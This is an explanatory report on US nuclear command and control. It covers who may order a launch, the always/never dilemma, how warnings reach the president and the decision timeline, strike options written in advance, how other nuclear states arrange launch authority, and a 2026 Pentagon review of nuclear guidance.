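# Nuclear command and control: how a launch order is authorised, authenticated, delivered and carried out, and who could stop it

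## What a nuclear launch system must do and must never do

Nuclear command and control is the set of arrangements by which a government directs its nuclear weapons. It determines who may order their use, how an order reaches the crews who hold the weapons, and what prevents anyone else from firing them. American officials usually add communications and call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) takes its definition from the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters. That definition covers "facilities, equipment, communications, procedures, and personnel", so NC3 includes both a radar in Greenland and the checklist in a missile crew's bunker.

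The purpose of a nuclear launch system is deterrence, which means persuading an opponent not to attack because the retaliation would be too damaging. General Robert Kehler led US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for American nuclear forces, from 2011 to 2013. He told a Senate hearing in November 2017 that deterrence exists when an adversary expects an attack to fail, or to bring unacceptable consequences, or both. The hearing record is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). Neither chamber's foreign relations committee had met on that authority since 1976.

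### The weapons and the work

The United States has three kinds of long-range nuclear force, known as the triad. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic nuclear forces gives the current numbers. The Air Force keeps 400 Minuteman III intercontinental ballistic missiles, each with one warhead, in underground silos in Wyoming, Montana and North Dakota. The Navy has 14 Ohio-class submarines, each of which carried 20 Trident missiles under New START, the treaty with Russia that expired in February 2026. The Air Force also has 20 B-2 and 74 B-52H bombers, though the 2022 treaty count included only 46 of the B-52s. In that count, submarines carried 981 of the 1,420 deployed warheads, but each deployed bomber was counted as carrying one warhead when it could carry up to 20 weapons.

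The triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers exists partly because each military service wanted a share of the arsenal. The Pentagon later argued that the three have complementary strengths. Their differences also affect how an order reaches them. A silo is easy to reach by cable, but an opponent knows exactly where it is. A submerged submarine is very hard to find, but it is also hard to contact because seawater blocks most radio signals. A bomber has to take off before enemy warheads arrive, and Kehler testified that bombers no longer stand loaded and ready to do so unless someone orders them back to alert.

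For all three forces, the command system must warn of an attack, let the president and advisers confer, support the decision, transmit the order, and see that crews execute it. The Congressional Research Service, in a second *Defense Primer* (2026), on NC3, adds that the system must work at all times, including during and after an attack on the United States. The Pentagon divides the work a little differently, into situation monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management. Planning and force management happen long before any crisis, when staff officers write strike options and the services train crews. Cortino and Murphy warn that these functions would become hard to separate once leaders were short of time. Senator Benjamin Cardin told the hearing that a missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States.

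Nobody designed this system as a whole. Cortino and Murphy trace it to 1955, when the United States and Canada developed a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle to detect Soviet bombers. By the time the line was completed in 1957, the Soviet Union had an intercontinental missile, which those radars could not detect. The Air Force added missile-warning radars by 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s. Later additions were also piecemeal, often made under separate services with separate budgets. The system now has some 250 components.

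### The always/never dilemma

A country needs two assurances about its nuclear weapons at once, according to Peter Feaver, the Duke University political scientist who named this problem. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) writes that the country must always be able to present a credible nuclear strike capability, even in the direst circumstances. There must also never be an accidental or unauthorised use, since a single detonation might start an escalation that threatens civilisation. Arceneaux (2023) writes more briefly in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability* that every nuclear state's weapons should always launch when ordered and never without proper authorisation.

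Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied the accidents and near misses of the Cold War, is harsher. In a passage from *The Limits of Safety* (1993), reproduced in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he writes that political authorities had asked the military commands "to do the impossible". The authorities wanted forces that could destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, whether the United States had struck first or had already suffered a catastrophic attack. They also wanted there never to be a serious accident or unauthorised use. Sagan concludes that the commands did worse than people knew, but better than anyone should have expected. He blames the failures on limits that all organisations share, not on incompetence.

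A measure that helps a government meet one of these two demands often makes the other harder to meet. If a government gives field commanders permission in advance to fire, an arrangement known as predelegation, an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leadership. But more people are then in a position to fire wrongly, including, as Feaver notes, someone confused in battle. Adding layers of approval helps guard against wrongful firing, but Arceneaux points out that it also slows the response and makes the arsenal more vulnerable to an attack on the weapons or the leaders.

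Some safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use hinder an ordered strike more than others. US warheads contain sensors that block a nuclear detonation unless the weapon goes through the sequence of spin, gravity and altitude change expected in intended use. Dropping a warhead therefore will not by itself set off a nuclear detonation, and the sensors barely hinder a properly ordered strike. Permissive action links, which are coded locks that keep a weapon inert until someone enters the right code, are a greater hindrance because the code has to reach the person holding the weapon in wartime. Feaver worries that safeguards of this kind could make a system "fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe".

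Strict control can also be self-defeating. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which the more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to get round the rules to do their jobs, and the commanders may never learn of it. Past reviews found problems of this kind, in rules and in people, more often than faulty equipment.

Countries settle the dilemma differently, and Arceneaux sorts them by when they give lower-level commanders the ability to fire. Some do it in peacetime, some early in a crisis, and some only late. Arceneaux puts Russia and North Korea in the early-crisis group and China in the late group. Late delegation is the safest against accident and unwanted escalation, but it carries a greater risk that the country cannot answer a first strike. The ability to fire is physical, and a crew may have it without having the authority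 to fire.

### Working after an attack

The "always" requirement still applies just after an enemy has attacked the command system. A system is survivable if a lawful decision-maker can still get an order to some of the weapons after an attack, even if individual radars and headquarters are lost. The Pentagon's planners therefore rely on duplicate links, dispersed sites and mobile command posts, including aircraft. They have to allow for cyber attack, attacks on satellites, and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, which can disable electronics far away.

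Survivable weapons do not compensate for the loss of the command system. A submarine may survive an attack undamaged, but if no order can reach it, its missiles deter nobody unless its captain already has permission to fire. That would again be predelegation, with the risks that Feaver and Arceneaux describe.

Deterrence depends on what an opponent believes. Feaver argues that an adversary who thinks a clever first strike could make the US arsenal unusable has a powerful incentive to strike first and early in any crisis. Winnefeld (2019), a retired admiral and former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, writes that stable deterrence between any two countries requires that neither be able to carry out a successful first strike. Kehler's written testimony applied this principle to the command system, which should leave an adversary no hope of "disconnecting" the president from the forces.

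Doubt about whether the command system would survive can also push the side that fears attack to launch early. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019), Davis, a former Pentagon official, recalls that by the mid-1980s the most credible assessment was that the United States could retaliate massively after a Soviet first strike, though perhaps less coherently after a surprise attack. There was still a worry that in an extreme crisis military leaders would tell the president to launch before the Soviet missiles landed, or even to strike first, because nobody could be certain the command system would still work afterwards. A survivable system helps with both halves of the dilemma, because a president who trusts it has less reason to hurry, and a less hurried decision is less likely to rest on a mistake. Davis even proposes that planners assume a response to a surprise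 attack could wait many hours. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that sustaining and modernising NC3 would cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034.

### Positive and negative control

Specialists use "positive control" for the measures that make sure an authorised launch happens, such as spare radio links and trained crews. "Negative control" means the measures that prevent an unauthorised launch, such as locks, codes, and the rule that no one may carry out a critical nuclear task alone. Kehler described the American system as an attempt to enable authorised use while preventing unauthorised, accidental or inadvertent use.

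A small calculation with invented numbers shows how one design choice moves risk between launching without a valid order and failing to launch when there is one. Suppose two people each have a key. Each has a 1% chance of turning it when there is no valid order, and a 1% chance of failing to turn it when there is one.

Suppose two people each have a 1% chance of turning their key without a genuine order and a 1% chance of failing to turn it when the order is genuine, and that their errors are independent. If a launch needs both keys, the chance of a false launch is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. But either person can then block a genuine order. The chance that both turn their keys is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the order fails 1.99% of the time. If either key is enough, the chance of a false launch is 1.99%, and a genuine order fails 0.01% of the time.

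| Rule | False launch, when there is no order | Failure, when there is an order |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one key | 1% | 1% |
| Two people, both keys needed | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two people, either key enough | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three people, any two keys needed | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The last row shows that the dilemma can be eased. Requiring keys from any two of three people improves both figures compared with a single key-holder, but it means more people to train and vet, and more sites to protect. The members of an American missile crew turn their keys together, and a launch requires votes from more than one crew.

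The table assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one person's error makes the other's no more likely. But real errors can share a cause. If a misleading message that would convince both people arrives on 0.1% of the occasions when there is no order, the false-launch rate under the both-keys rule is at least 0.1%, ten times the figure in the table. Adding keys would not bring the rate below 0.1% if the same message convinced everyone. Preventing a false launch therefore depends heavily on proving that a message is genuine before anyone touches a key.

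Crews must meet the "never" requirement every day of their service, but they may never have to launch. A 0.01% risk of error each day would add up to about 3.6% over a year, which is far too high for a nuclear weapon.

### Who wakes whom

Positive and negative control cover whether a launch order is authorised and whether it gets through, but an authorised order can still be a terrible mistake. Davis argues that a decision to use nuclear weapons also has to be rational and well informed, and that most of the effort on NC3 has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides.

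The strength of the safeguards against a bad decision depends on how the decision arises. At the 2017 hearing, Feaver distinguished scenarios by who wakes whom. In one, the military wakes the president because an attack is on its way or under way. The president has minutes and decides alone, and Feaver expected the system to carry out the order. Kehler added that officers would by then be working from a "playbook" of options that lawyers had already vetted. With so little time for argument, the main protection against error is the quality of the warning.

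In the other scenario, the president wakes the military, perhaps in anger, and wants a strike. This would be first use, also called a first strike, which means using nuclear weapons before an opponent has used them. The United States has kept that option. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon policy chief, testified that even the Obama administration had adopted no formal policy against it. In this scenario, no incoming missile limits the time for a decision. Feaver argued that the president would need the cooperation of many people, who would ask what had happened and why, and that their questions would slow the process.

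The president alone has the power to give the order in both scenarios, as the committee's chairman, Bob Corker, pointed out. The scenarios differ in how much time is available and how many people are involved. Feaver was describing what he expected people to do, in situations that Kehler called hypothetical.

Some cases fall between the two. McKeon thought a missile on a launch pad, with good intelligence that its owner meant to fire it at the United States, was a fairly clear case of imminent attack. As the evidence gets weaker, a strike looks more like preventive war, and the president has more time to consult. In a false alarm, the military would alert the president in good faith, the president would have minutes to decide, and a launch ordered as retaliation would in fact be first use.

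## Who may order a launch

Only the president may order the United States to use nuclear weapons, and the president does not need anyone's agreement. Officials and scholars call this rule sole authority. It did not exist when the United States dropped the first two atomic bombs.

### A rule to hold the generals back

*All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces the paperwork behind the order to bomb Japan. The order went out on 25 July 1945 with the approval of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. It listed four cities as targets and covered both the first bomb and later ones, which were to be dropped as soon as the project staff had them ready. President Harry Truman knew of the plan and let it go ahead. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as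 "one of noninterference".

On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that a third bomb would be ready to drop in the first suitable weather after 17 or 18 August. The July order did not require anyone to go back to the president before dropping it, but Marshall wrote in a handwritten reply that it was "not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President". Japan had offered to surrender that morning, and Truman told the cabinet that the war would go on but the atomic bombing would stop. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible.

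The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the bombs from the Army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed. The president could direct the commission to hand weapons over to the military for whatever use he thought national defence required. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, notes that the Act contains no rule about using the weapons, and reads it as only making the president the one person who can release them to the military. Truman claimed more, announcing in November 1946 that "by law, only the President can authorize the use of the atomic bomb". Wellerstein's reading is closer to the text, but the difference hardly mattered while the commission had the bombs. They had no locks, so anyone who held one could set it off, and Truman controlled their use by not handing them over.

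In July 1948, with the Soviet Union blockading Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal pressed Truman to return custody of atomic weapons to the armed forces. Truman answered that the decision to use the bomb would stay in the president's hands, and that it would not do "to have some dashing lieutenant colonel decide" when to drop one. Six days later he heard both sides of the dispute and refused again, saying the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it wiped out women, children and unarmed people.

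The formal rule of September 1948 began in May, when Kenneth Royall, the secretary of the Army, asked who was entitled to authorise the use of atomic weapons. Royall thought it might be the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, acting on their own initiative, or the president, or someone else. Edmund Gullion, a State Department official, replied that it was hard to see where the authority could lie except with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs. *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, in the online collection The President and the Bomb, reproduces both notes as evidence that presidential control was not yet obvious to everyone in the government.

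The National Security Council answered Royall in NSC-30, whose conclusions it adopted on 16 September 1948. In a war, the "Chief Executive" would decide on the use of atomic weapons "when he considers such decision to be required". The paper also concluded that the armed forces must be ready to use the weapons promptly, and that nobody should decide yet whether or when to use them. The council did not want Moscow to suspect any reluctance to use them, because even a hint of it might provoke an attack.

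### From restraint to speed

Most accounts of sole authority say that its purpose reversed, from restraining the military to allowing a fast launch. William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina, in a book that Knight-Boyle quotes, write that the original reason for giving the president sole authority over nuclear weapons had "nothing to do with the need to use them quickly". Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, also traces the rule to Truman's wish to restrain generals. Truman's recorded statements from the summer of 1948 all fit this account. Royall's argument fits it less well, because before the rule existed he already wanted the question settled so that there would be "no delay" if the United States came under sudden attack.

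Truman's successors kept the rule for reasons that had less and less to do with generals. Knight-Boyle dates the first change in those reasons to the Korean War, when the question was how far allies could restrict the president's decisions. The British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington in 1950 to get a written promise of consultation before any atomic attack. Truman would say only that he wished to keep Attlee informed. Later agreements went further, but a British-American agreement of 1958 made consultation depend on "circumstances at the time", and NATO guidelines of 1962 promised it only "if time permits".

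Time had become the main difficulty. In the late 1940s the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, planned on 40 to 45 days to get ready for war, but by 1957 it planned on two hours. Warning was poor and the links from the president to the bombers were worse, so President Dwight Eisenhower gave some commanders permission in advance to fire. Better communications later let presidents withdraw that permission and still answer an attack quickly. By then the usual defence of sole authority was that one person can decide faster than several. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director quoted in the Congressional Research Service's primer on launch authority, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness".

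Wellerstein sets out two arguments for a single decision-maker, speed and deterrence. Speed matters most to a country that fears losing its weapons or its command system unless it fires at once. Deterrence could weaken if a launch needed the agreement of two or three people, because an enemy might think it could block retaliation by killing one of them, or might expect them to disagree. The strength of the speed argument depends on whether the United States must fire before enemy warheads land. Perry and Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied command and control for years, argued that the country could absorb a first strike and retaliate afterwards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017) adds that few situations need an immediate decision.

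Neither argument does much to justify letting one person decide on first use, when no missile is on its way and an enemy has less to gain from killing a second official. Truman's reason is still a good one for keeping that decision away from military officers, but it does not explain why a second civilian should have no say.

### The law today

Sources attribute the president's authority to order a launch to the Constitution, to tradition, or to both. The Congressional Research Service describes it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Lewis and Tertrais (2019) write more cautiously in *The Finger on the Button*, a comparison of the nuclear-armed states, that the president holds it "by tradition, if not by right". A 2013 Pentagon report to Congress cited both "decades-long practice" and the president's position as commander in chief.

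No statute requires the president to get anyone's consent before ordering a launch. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president does not need the agreement of military leaders or Congress, and neither can overrule the order. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the courts cannot lawfully stop it either. The law of armed conflict still applies, and officers are bound to follow only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service sees no other legal barrier, even to first use. Lewis and Tertrais, however, point to a long-running constitutional argument over the War Powers Act of 1973 and whether a president may lawfully strike first without authorisation from Congress.

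The latest published confirmation of the rule is in the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), which states that "the President remains the sole authority to direct U.S. nuclear employment". The report is the public summary of classified guidance on how the forces should plan for nuclear use, which President Joseph Biden reportedly issued in April 2024 (Mount and Kristensen, *Biden Nuclear Weapons Employment Guidance Leaves Nuclear Decisions to Trump*, 2024).

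Liang (2026) reports in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* that, under the Trump administration, the Pentagon is reviewing nuclear strategy to inform new presidential guidance. The law requires a summary to reach Congress 60 days before any changes take effect. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced new guidance by early December 2026. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary who leads the review, has described its aim as giving the president more options, especially limited ones. He repeated this in testimony that Klippenstein (2026) published at the end of September in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*. The president would still decide whether to use any of the added options.

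In August, Colby said that the work on the employment guidance was "more about the commander of STRATCOM and his responsibilities" and about the defense secretary's authorities, and that the review would stay secret (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say*, 2026). The remark is hard to interpret, but he was most likely referring to planning. Under the existing arrangements, the president sets objectives, the secretary turns them into direction for the military, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs adds more detailed instructions, and planners then write the strike options. Nothing public suggests that the review would give the secretary or the STRATCOM commander a share in the decision to launch.

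### Advising, transmitting and authorising

A president considering a strike would probably have the secretary, the chairman and the STRATCOM commander on the line, but on paper they have separate roles and do not decide together. Authorising means making the decision that turns an option into an order. Advising means giving an opinion that the president may ignore. Transmitting means confirming that the order is the president's and passing it to the forces.

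| Post | Advises | Transmits or carries out | Authorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | | | Yes, alone |
| Defense secretary | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Yes | Yes, at least through the chairman's staff | No |
| STRATCOM commander | Yes | Yes, carries out the order | No |

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in a memorandum to Congress in September 2021 that the chairman is in the "chain of communication" but not the "chain of command" for a nuclear launch. If the president ordered a launch, the chairman would join a conference to authenticate the order, or check that it came from the president, and to make sure the president was "fully informed" of what it would do. Officers at the National Military Command Center (NMCC), the Pentagon command post that links the president to the forces, do the routine work of checking and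 sending orders.

The STRATCOM commander advises the president and carries out the launch order. General John Hyten told senators at a confirmation hearing that the commander's job was to give advice and that the president had the authority to order a launch. Once the order arrives, STRATCOM prepares and launches the weapons for the option the president has chosen. For American weapons based in Europe, Lewis and Tertrais think the order would probably go through US European Command instead.

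### Whether the defense secretary is a necessary link

Sources disagree about whether the secretary of defense has a necessary role in a launch order. The case for one starts from a Pentagon directive, dated 1974 in its unclassified version, in which the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary and then through the Joint Chiefs to the commanders. Brian McKeon, the former Pentagon policy chief, told the Senate in 2017 that the chain ran from the president to the secretary to the STRATCOM commander. A 2016 Congressional Research Service fact sheet went further, stating that the secretary establishes the legality of an order by confirming that it came from the president. The 2017 update was vaguer about the secretary's role.

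Wellerstein (2017), in *The President and the Bomb, Part III*, concludes from a search for documents that the secretary of defense is not essential to a launch order, though he had earlier thought the secretary might be. He cites Air Force doctrine from 2015, under which an order goes from the president through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the commanders, with no mention of the secretary. Perry, asked directly whether the secretary was in the chain, said no. Blair called the question a red herring and read the 1974 directive as mainly an attempt to make the services spend money on vulnerable national command posts. Wellerstein found that published statements that the secretary is needed restated that directive, which the Pentagon cancelled in 2014, or repeated one another.

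The law on the ordinary chain of command includes the secretary, but it lets the president direct otherwise, and any such direction on nuclear orders may be classified. The evidence therefore favours Perry and Blair. McKeon's testimony is the best evidence against them, but it is consistent with their account if he was describing the normal route for military orders, which a president could bypass. Being on that route would not give the secretary a veto anyway. Lewis and Tertrais still see "lingering uncertainty" about the exact roles, but they are clear that neither the secretary nor the chairman can veto an order.

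The published record also does not settle whether a launch order must now go through the chairman or the STRATCOM commander. An Air Force officer and a historian told Wellerstein that "the chairman" in military doctrine usually means the chairman's staff, so the chairman might not have to be involved personally. In 2019 Wellerstein wrote that the STRATCOM commander would have to participate in carrying out an order. Blair had told him that the 1974 directive was meant to let orders go straight from the Pentagon war room to the firing crews, which made the commanders in between less important.

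### One person or a group

Wellerstein judges that a single leader appears to hold the authority to order a launch in practically every nuclear-armed state. The country studies by Lewis and Tertrais mostly support this, but they also show that a leader who can make the decision alone may still need other people's help to act on it.

Britain and France are the closest to the American rule. Under British government policy, only the prime minister can authorise nuclear use. During the Cold War the plan was reportedly for senior ministers to decide together, with the prime minister empowered to act for the government. A prime minister with time might still consult colleagues. The historian Peter Hennessy surmised that the chief of the defence staff must add a second set of codes. Lewis and Tertrais think this is wrong, but the former officials who dispute it are unnamed, so readers cannot weigh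 their word against Hennessy's.

The French president need not consult anyone either. Testimony suggests that the general who heads the president's personal military staff enters a separate code to authenticate the order. A separate security chain, usually involving a dedicated unit of the gendarmerie, then checks that the forces are carrying out the president's order.

The evidence that a launch order needs more than one leader is strongest for Russia. Its 2014 military doctrine gives the decision to the president, but Valery Yarynich wrote in a 2003 reference work on Russian command and control that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff prepare the permission together. Blair wrote in 1993 that in the late Soviet system the president and the minister sent separate codes, which the chief of the General Staff combined before adding another. If that still holds,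 Lewis and Tertrais reason, the minister and the chief could each be essential to a launch. They list this as an open question, and the sources behind it are now more than twenty years old. They also ask whether Dmitry Medvedev, as president from 2008 to 2012, could have ordered a launch without the approval of Vladimir Putin, then prime minister.

China's official texts place its nuclear forces under the direct command of the Central Military Commission, which had seven members when the Communist Party chose it in 2017. Xi Jinping, its chairman, was the only civilian, so Lewis and Tertrais infer that he would probably decide alone, though they allow that the party's top political committee might be consulted if there were time. This inference rests on the commission's membership, without testimony of the kind available for Washington or London. Another analyst, Gregory Kulacki, maintains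 that China's missiles and warheads are under different commands and that each needs its own order, which would spread the ability to launch more widely than the authority to order a launch.

The evidence is thinnest for Israel, because its government does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons. Under Israel's basic laws, only the government may decide to begin a war. The armed forces answer to the defence minister on the government's behalf, so the prime minister has no statutory command over them. Read literally, these laws would make a nuclear first strike a collective decision. Lewis and Tertrais caution that law and practice both leave room for a more flexible arrangement, and no published Israeli rule explicitly covers nuclear weapons.

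## From warning to decision in a few minutes

American planners designed the launch system mainly for a surprise Soviet missile attack, in which the president would have to choose a response before the missiles landed. Knight-Boyle finds that the system still works as it did then. The deadline depends on missile flight time, which has not changed.

### Two kinds of sensor

A long-range missile burns its engines for four to seven minutes after launch, and infrared satellites can detect the hot plume. Blair (2020), in *Loose cannons*, puts the first detection at about one minute after launch. Ground stations process the data and send it at once to the NMCC, to STRATCOM, and to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning organisation in Colorado.

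Radar confirms the launch later. The United States has five large warning radars, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, with a range of about 3,000 miles. They detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it started, and track it so that computers can estimate where the warheads will land.

Warning officers compare infrared and radar data because the two kinds of sensor work differently. Infrared sensors detect heat and radars detect echoes, so a fault or natural phenomenon that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to affect the other in the same way. Agreement between them is the main technical safeguard against a false alarm, but it affects only how confident the officers can be. The president does not have to wait for it and, as Knight-Boyle points out, could order a launch before any radar data arrived.

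The satellites also gave presidents the choice they now face of whether to launch under attack, which means firing after detecting an attack and before it lands. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) draws on Blair's earlier work to estimate that the satellites added about 15 minutes to the warning of a Soviet missile attack. Before they came into service in the early 1970s, there was too little time to launch under attack.

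Newer weapons are making warnings harder to interpret. Hypersonic glide vehicles can change course after leaving their rockets, so officers may know that a missile is coming but not where it is going. Sensors cannot show whether a missile carries a nuclear or a conventional warhead. Blair reports that officers notified George W. Bush and Barack Obama of ambiguous launches several times as they happened, and that no president was notified this way during the Cold War.

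### From the duty officers to the president

About four minutes after launch, the warning teams at NORAD and STRATCOM have to state whether they have no, medium or high confidence that a missile attack on North America is under way. In judging this, they also consider other intelligence and the international situation. According to Knight-Boyle, officers are more likely to notify the president if the United States is already in a crisis with the country that launched.

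Kehler, the former STRATCOM commander, told Knight-Boyle that the next step is "graduated". Duty officers first bring in specialists to work out what is happening, then more senior people, and finally the president if necessary. In most cases the defense secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would hear first and ask for the president to join. In a massive surprise attack, the STRATCOM commander or the general in charge of the NMCC would probably bring in the president immediately.

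Accounts differ on how the call would reach the president. Greg Weaver, a former deputy director on the Joint Staff, says the NMCC contacts the White House Military Office, which connects the president to a secure line. Blair thought a STRATCOM commander on good terms with the president might phone directly, even on a mobile.

In Blair's account, once the president is on the line, an NMCC officer, who may be a one-star general or a colonel, has about one minute to describe the threat, the response options and their consequences, chiefly how many Russian civilians each option would kill. A military aide shows the president cards with the basic details. The vice president, the secretaries of state and defense and other advisers may be listening, but they speak only if the president asks them to. In exercises and real events, some have failed to join in time.

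In *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, Winnefeld (2019) lists what a president would need to consider, including whether the attack is real, what the enemy wants, how the enemy's leaders would react, the fallout on neighbouring countries and relations with allies. Winnefeld, who once commanded NORAD and watched many exercises, expects that a president would very probably be uncertain at the moment of decision.

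If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the NMCC turns the emergency conference into a formal decision conference. The president chooses an option during that conference and proves his or her identity with a code before the order goes out.

### Counting the minutes

The table below shows Blair's published timeline for an attack by Russian land-based missiles, beside a column for missiles from a submarine off the American coast. For the submarine attack, Blair gives only the flight time, 10 to 15 minutes. The other figures in that column are based on a 15-minute flight and the assumptions that each American step takes as long as in Blair's timeline and that the president is reachable at the earliest possible moment.

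| Step | Minutes after launch from Russian silos | Minutes after launch from a nearby submarine | Source for the silo figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | 1 | 1 | Blair |
| Warning teams state their confidence | 4 | 4 | Blair |
| President is notified | 4 to 9 | 4 | Blair |
| President hears the briefing | 9 to 10 | 4 to 5 | Blair |
| Ground radars detect the missiles | About 10 | Depends on the submarine's position | Knight-Boyle |
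| President decides | 17 | 10 at the latest | Blair |
| NMCC sends the order | 18 to 20 | 11 to 13 | Blair |
| First American silo missiles leave | 22 | 15 | Blair |
| First enemy warheads land | 27 to 30 | 15 | Blair |

In the silo case, the president has about seven minutes between the end of the briefing and the decision, and radar updates take up part of that time. The deadline is minute 17 because the NMCC then has to write and send the order, crews have to check it, and the missiles take five minutes to launch. The last ones leave as the first enemy warheads arrive.

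Other estimates are close to this one, and they differ partly because they measure from different moments. Knight-Boyle estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes after being notified. Ford counts about 20 minutes from the NORAD threat briefing to impact, with perhaps ten available for the decision. Ronald Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide how to respond to "a blip on a radar scope".

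The submarine column shows at most five minutes to decide, and even then only the first American missiles would launch before the first warheads landed. With a ten-minute flight there would be no time to decide. Warheads would hit Washington before the Montana silos, which could give the silos a few more minutes, but the president might be dead by then. Blair concluded that such short flights would rule out launch under attack. Cruise missiles fired from close to the coast might give no warning before the first explosion.

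American submarines do not need to meet the deadline, because those at sea would probably survive the attack. Their missiles take about 15 minutes to be ready after an order, so in Blair's timeline they start to launch at minute 35 or later, after the first Russian warheads have landed. The deadline matters mostly for the 400 missiles in silos and for getting an order out while the president and the command posts still exist.

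### Options written in advance

Nobody could plan a nuclear strike in seven minutes, so the president chooses from options that staff officers have already written. Working from the president's guidance, planners select targets and match weapons to them, weighing each weapon's yield, range and accuracy against the target's size and hardness. The options go into the "black book", which a military aide carries near the president at all times.

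Jimmy Carter complained that the book of strike options was too dense to use in a hurry, so officials reduced it to a simpler list. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the list to a "Denny's breakfast menu". The president can also choose none of the options and wait to see where the warheads land.

STRATCOM planners revise the options continually. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that planners would take silos off the target list if Russia dismantled them under an arms control agreement, and would add any new ones Russia built.

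Lawyers review the options at this stage because there would be no time later. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) publishes ten documents that STRATCOM released in 2019, most of them by its lawyers. The lawyers hold that no rule of international law bans nuclear weapons as such, and that a nuclear strike must meet the same tests as any other strike. The target must be a military objective, and the expected harm to civilians must be in proportion to the military advantage.

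One of them, a 2015 paper, gives specific advice on facilities that contribute to the enemy's war effort only by paying tax. It treats them as normally civilian, and so protected, but notes that some Pentagon handbooks consider such targets lawful and that American and allied experts dispute this. It also says planners would need intelligence on ownership, military links and likely civilian harm before proposing such a target.

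How much protection this review gives is open to dispute. Weaver told Knight-Boyle that an option killing 7 million Russian civilians could count as proportionate if planners could show the lawyers that it would save 170 million Americans. Blair thought it took "herculean sleight of mind" to reconcile the law with a plan of about 1,500 aimpoints, many hundreds of them inside large Russian and Chinese cities.

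If none of the options fits, STRATCOM can write a new one during a crisis, which it calls adaptive planning. Kehler used to give his staff scenarios that appeared nowhere in the guidance, to get them used to surprise. People with experience of the process told Knight-Boyle that planners could build a strike with a few weapons fairly quickly, but not one with hundreds of weapons for entirely new objectives. Lawyers at STRATCOM, the Pentagon and the Joint Staff would still review the new option, but more quickly than usual. Adaptive planning would therefore add very little in the half hour of a missile attack. It matters in a slower crisis, such as a regional war in which the president was considering a small strike.

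### The 2026 review and limited options

The Pentagon's current review of nuclear guidance focuses on regional wars of that kind. On 5 August 2026 NBC News reported that the review would give shorter-range, lower-yield weapons a larger role in a war with China or Russia. Colby, who leads the review, spoke at a STRATCOM conference in Omaha the same day. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* quotes him as more worried about a local war turning nuclear than about a surprise mass attack on the United States. He thought leaders in such a war could have extremely little time to decide, because one side might mistake a military move for preparation for an all-out attack.

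Colby argues for limited options on the grounds that threats to use the existing large ones are hard to believe. According to Liang, he said that a strategic strike could cause a catastrophe out of all proportion to the stakes, or that political leaders would refuse to order it. He wanted options that were "rationally employable" and had a chance of ending a conflict on acceptable terms.

Admiral Richard Correll, the STRATCOM commander, told reporters the aim was to raise the threshold at which an adversary would consider using nuclear weapons in a region. Both men said declared policy on when the United States might use nuclear weapons would not change. Neither made clear whether the added weapons were meant to respond to nuclear use or to use nuclear weapons first.

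NBC also reported that the review would put less weight on "damage limitation", the requirement that American forces be able to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) says this could be beneficial because a smaller requirement would weaken the case for a larger strategic arsenal. It also raises the question of whether the United States would rely more on threats to use nuclear weapons first.

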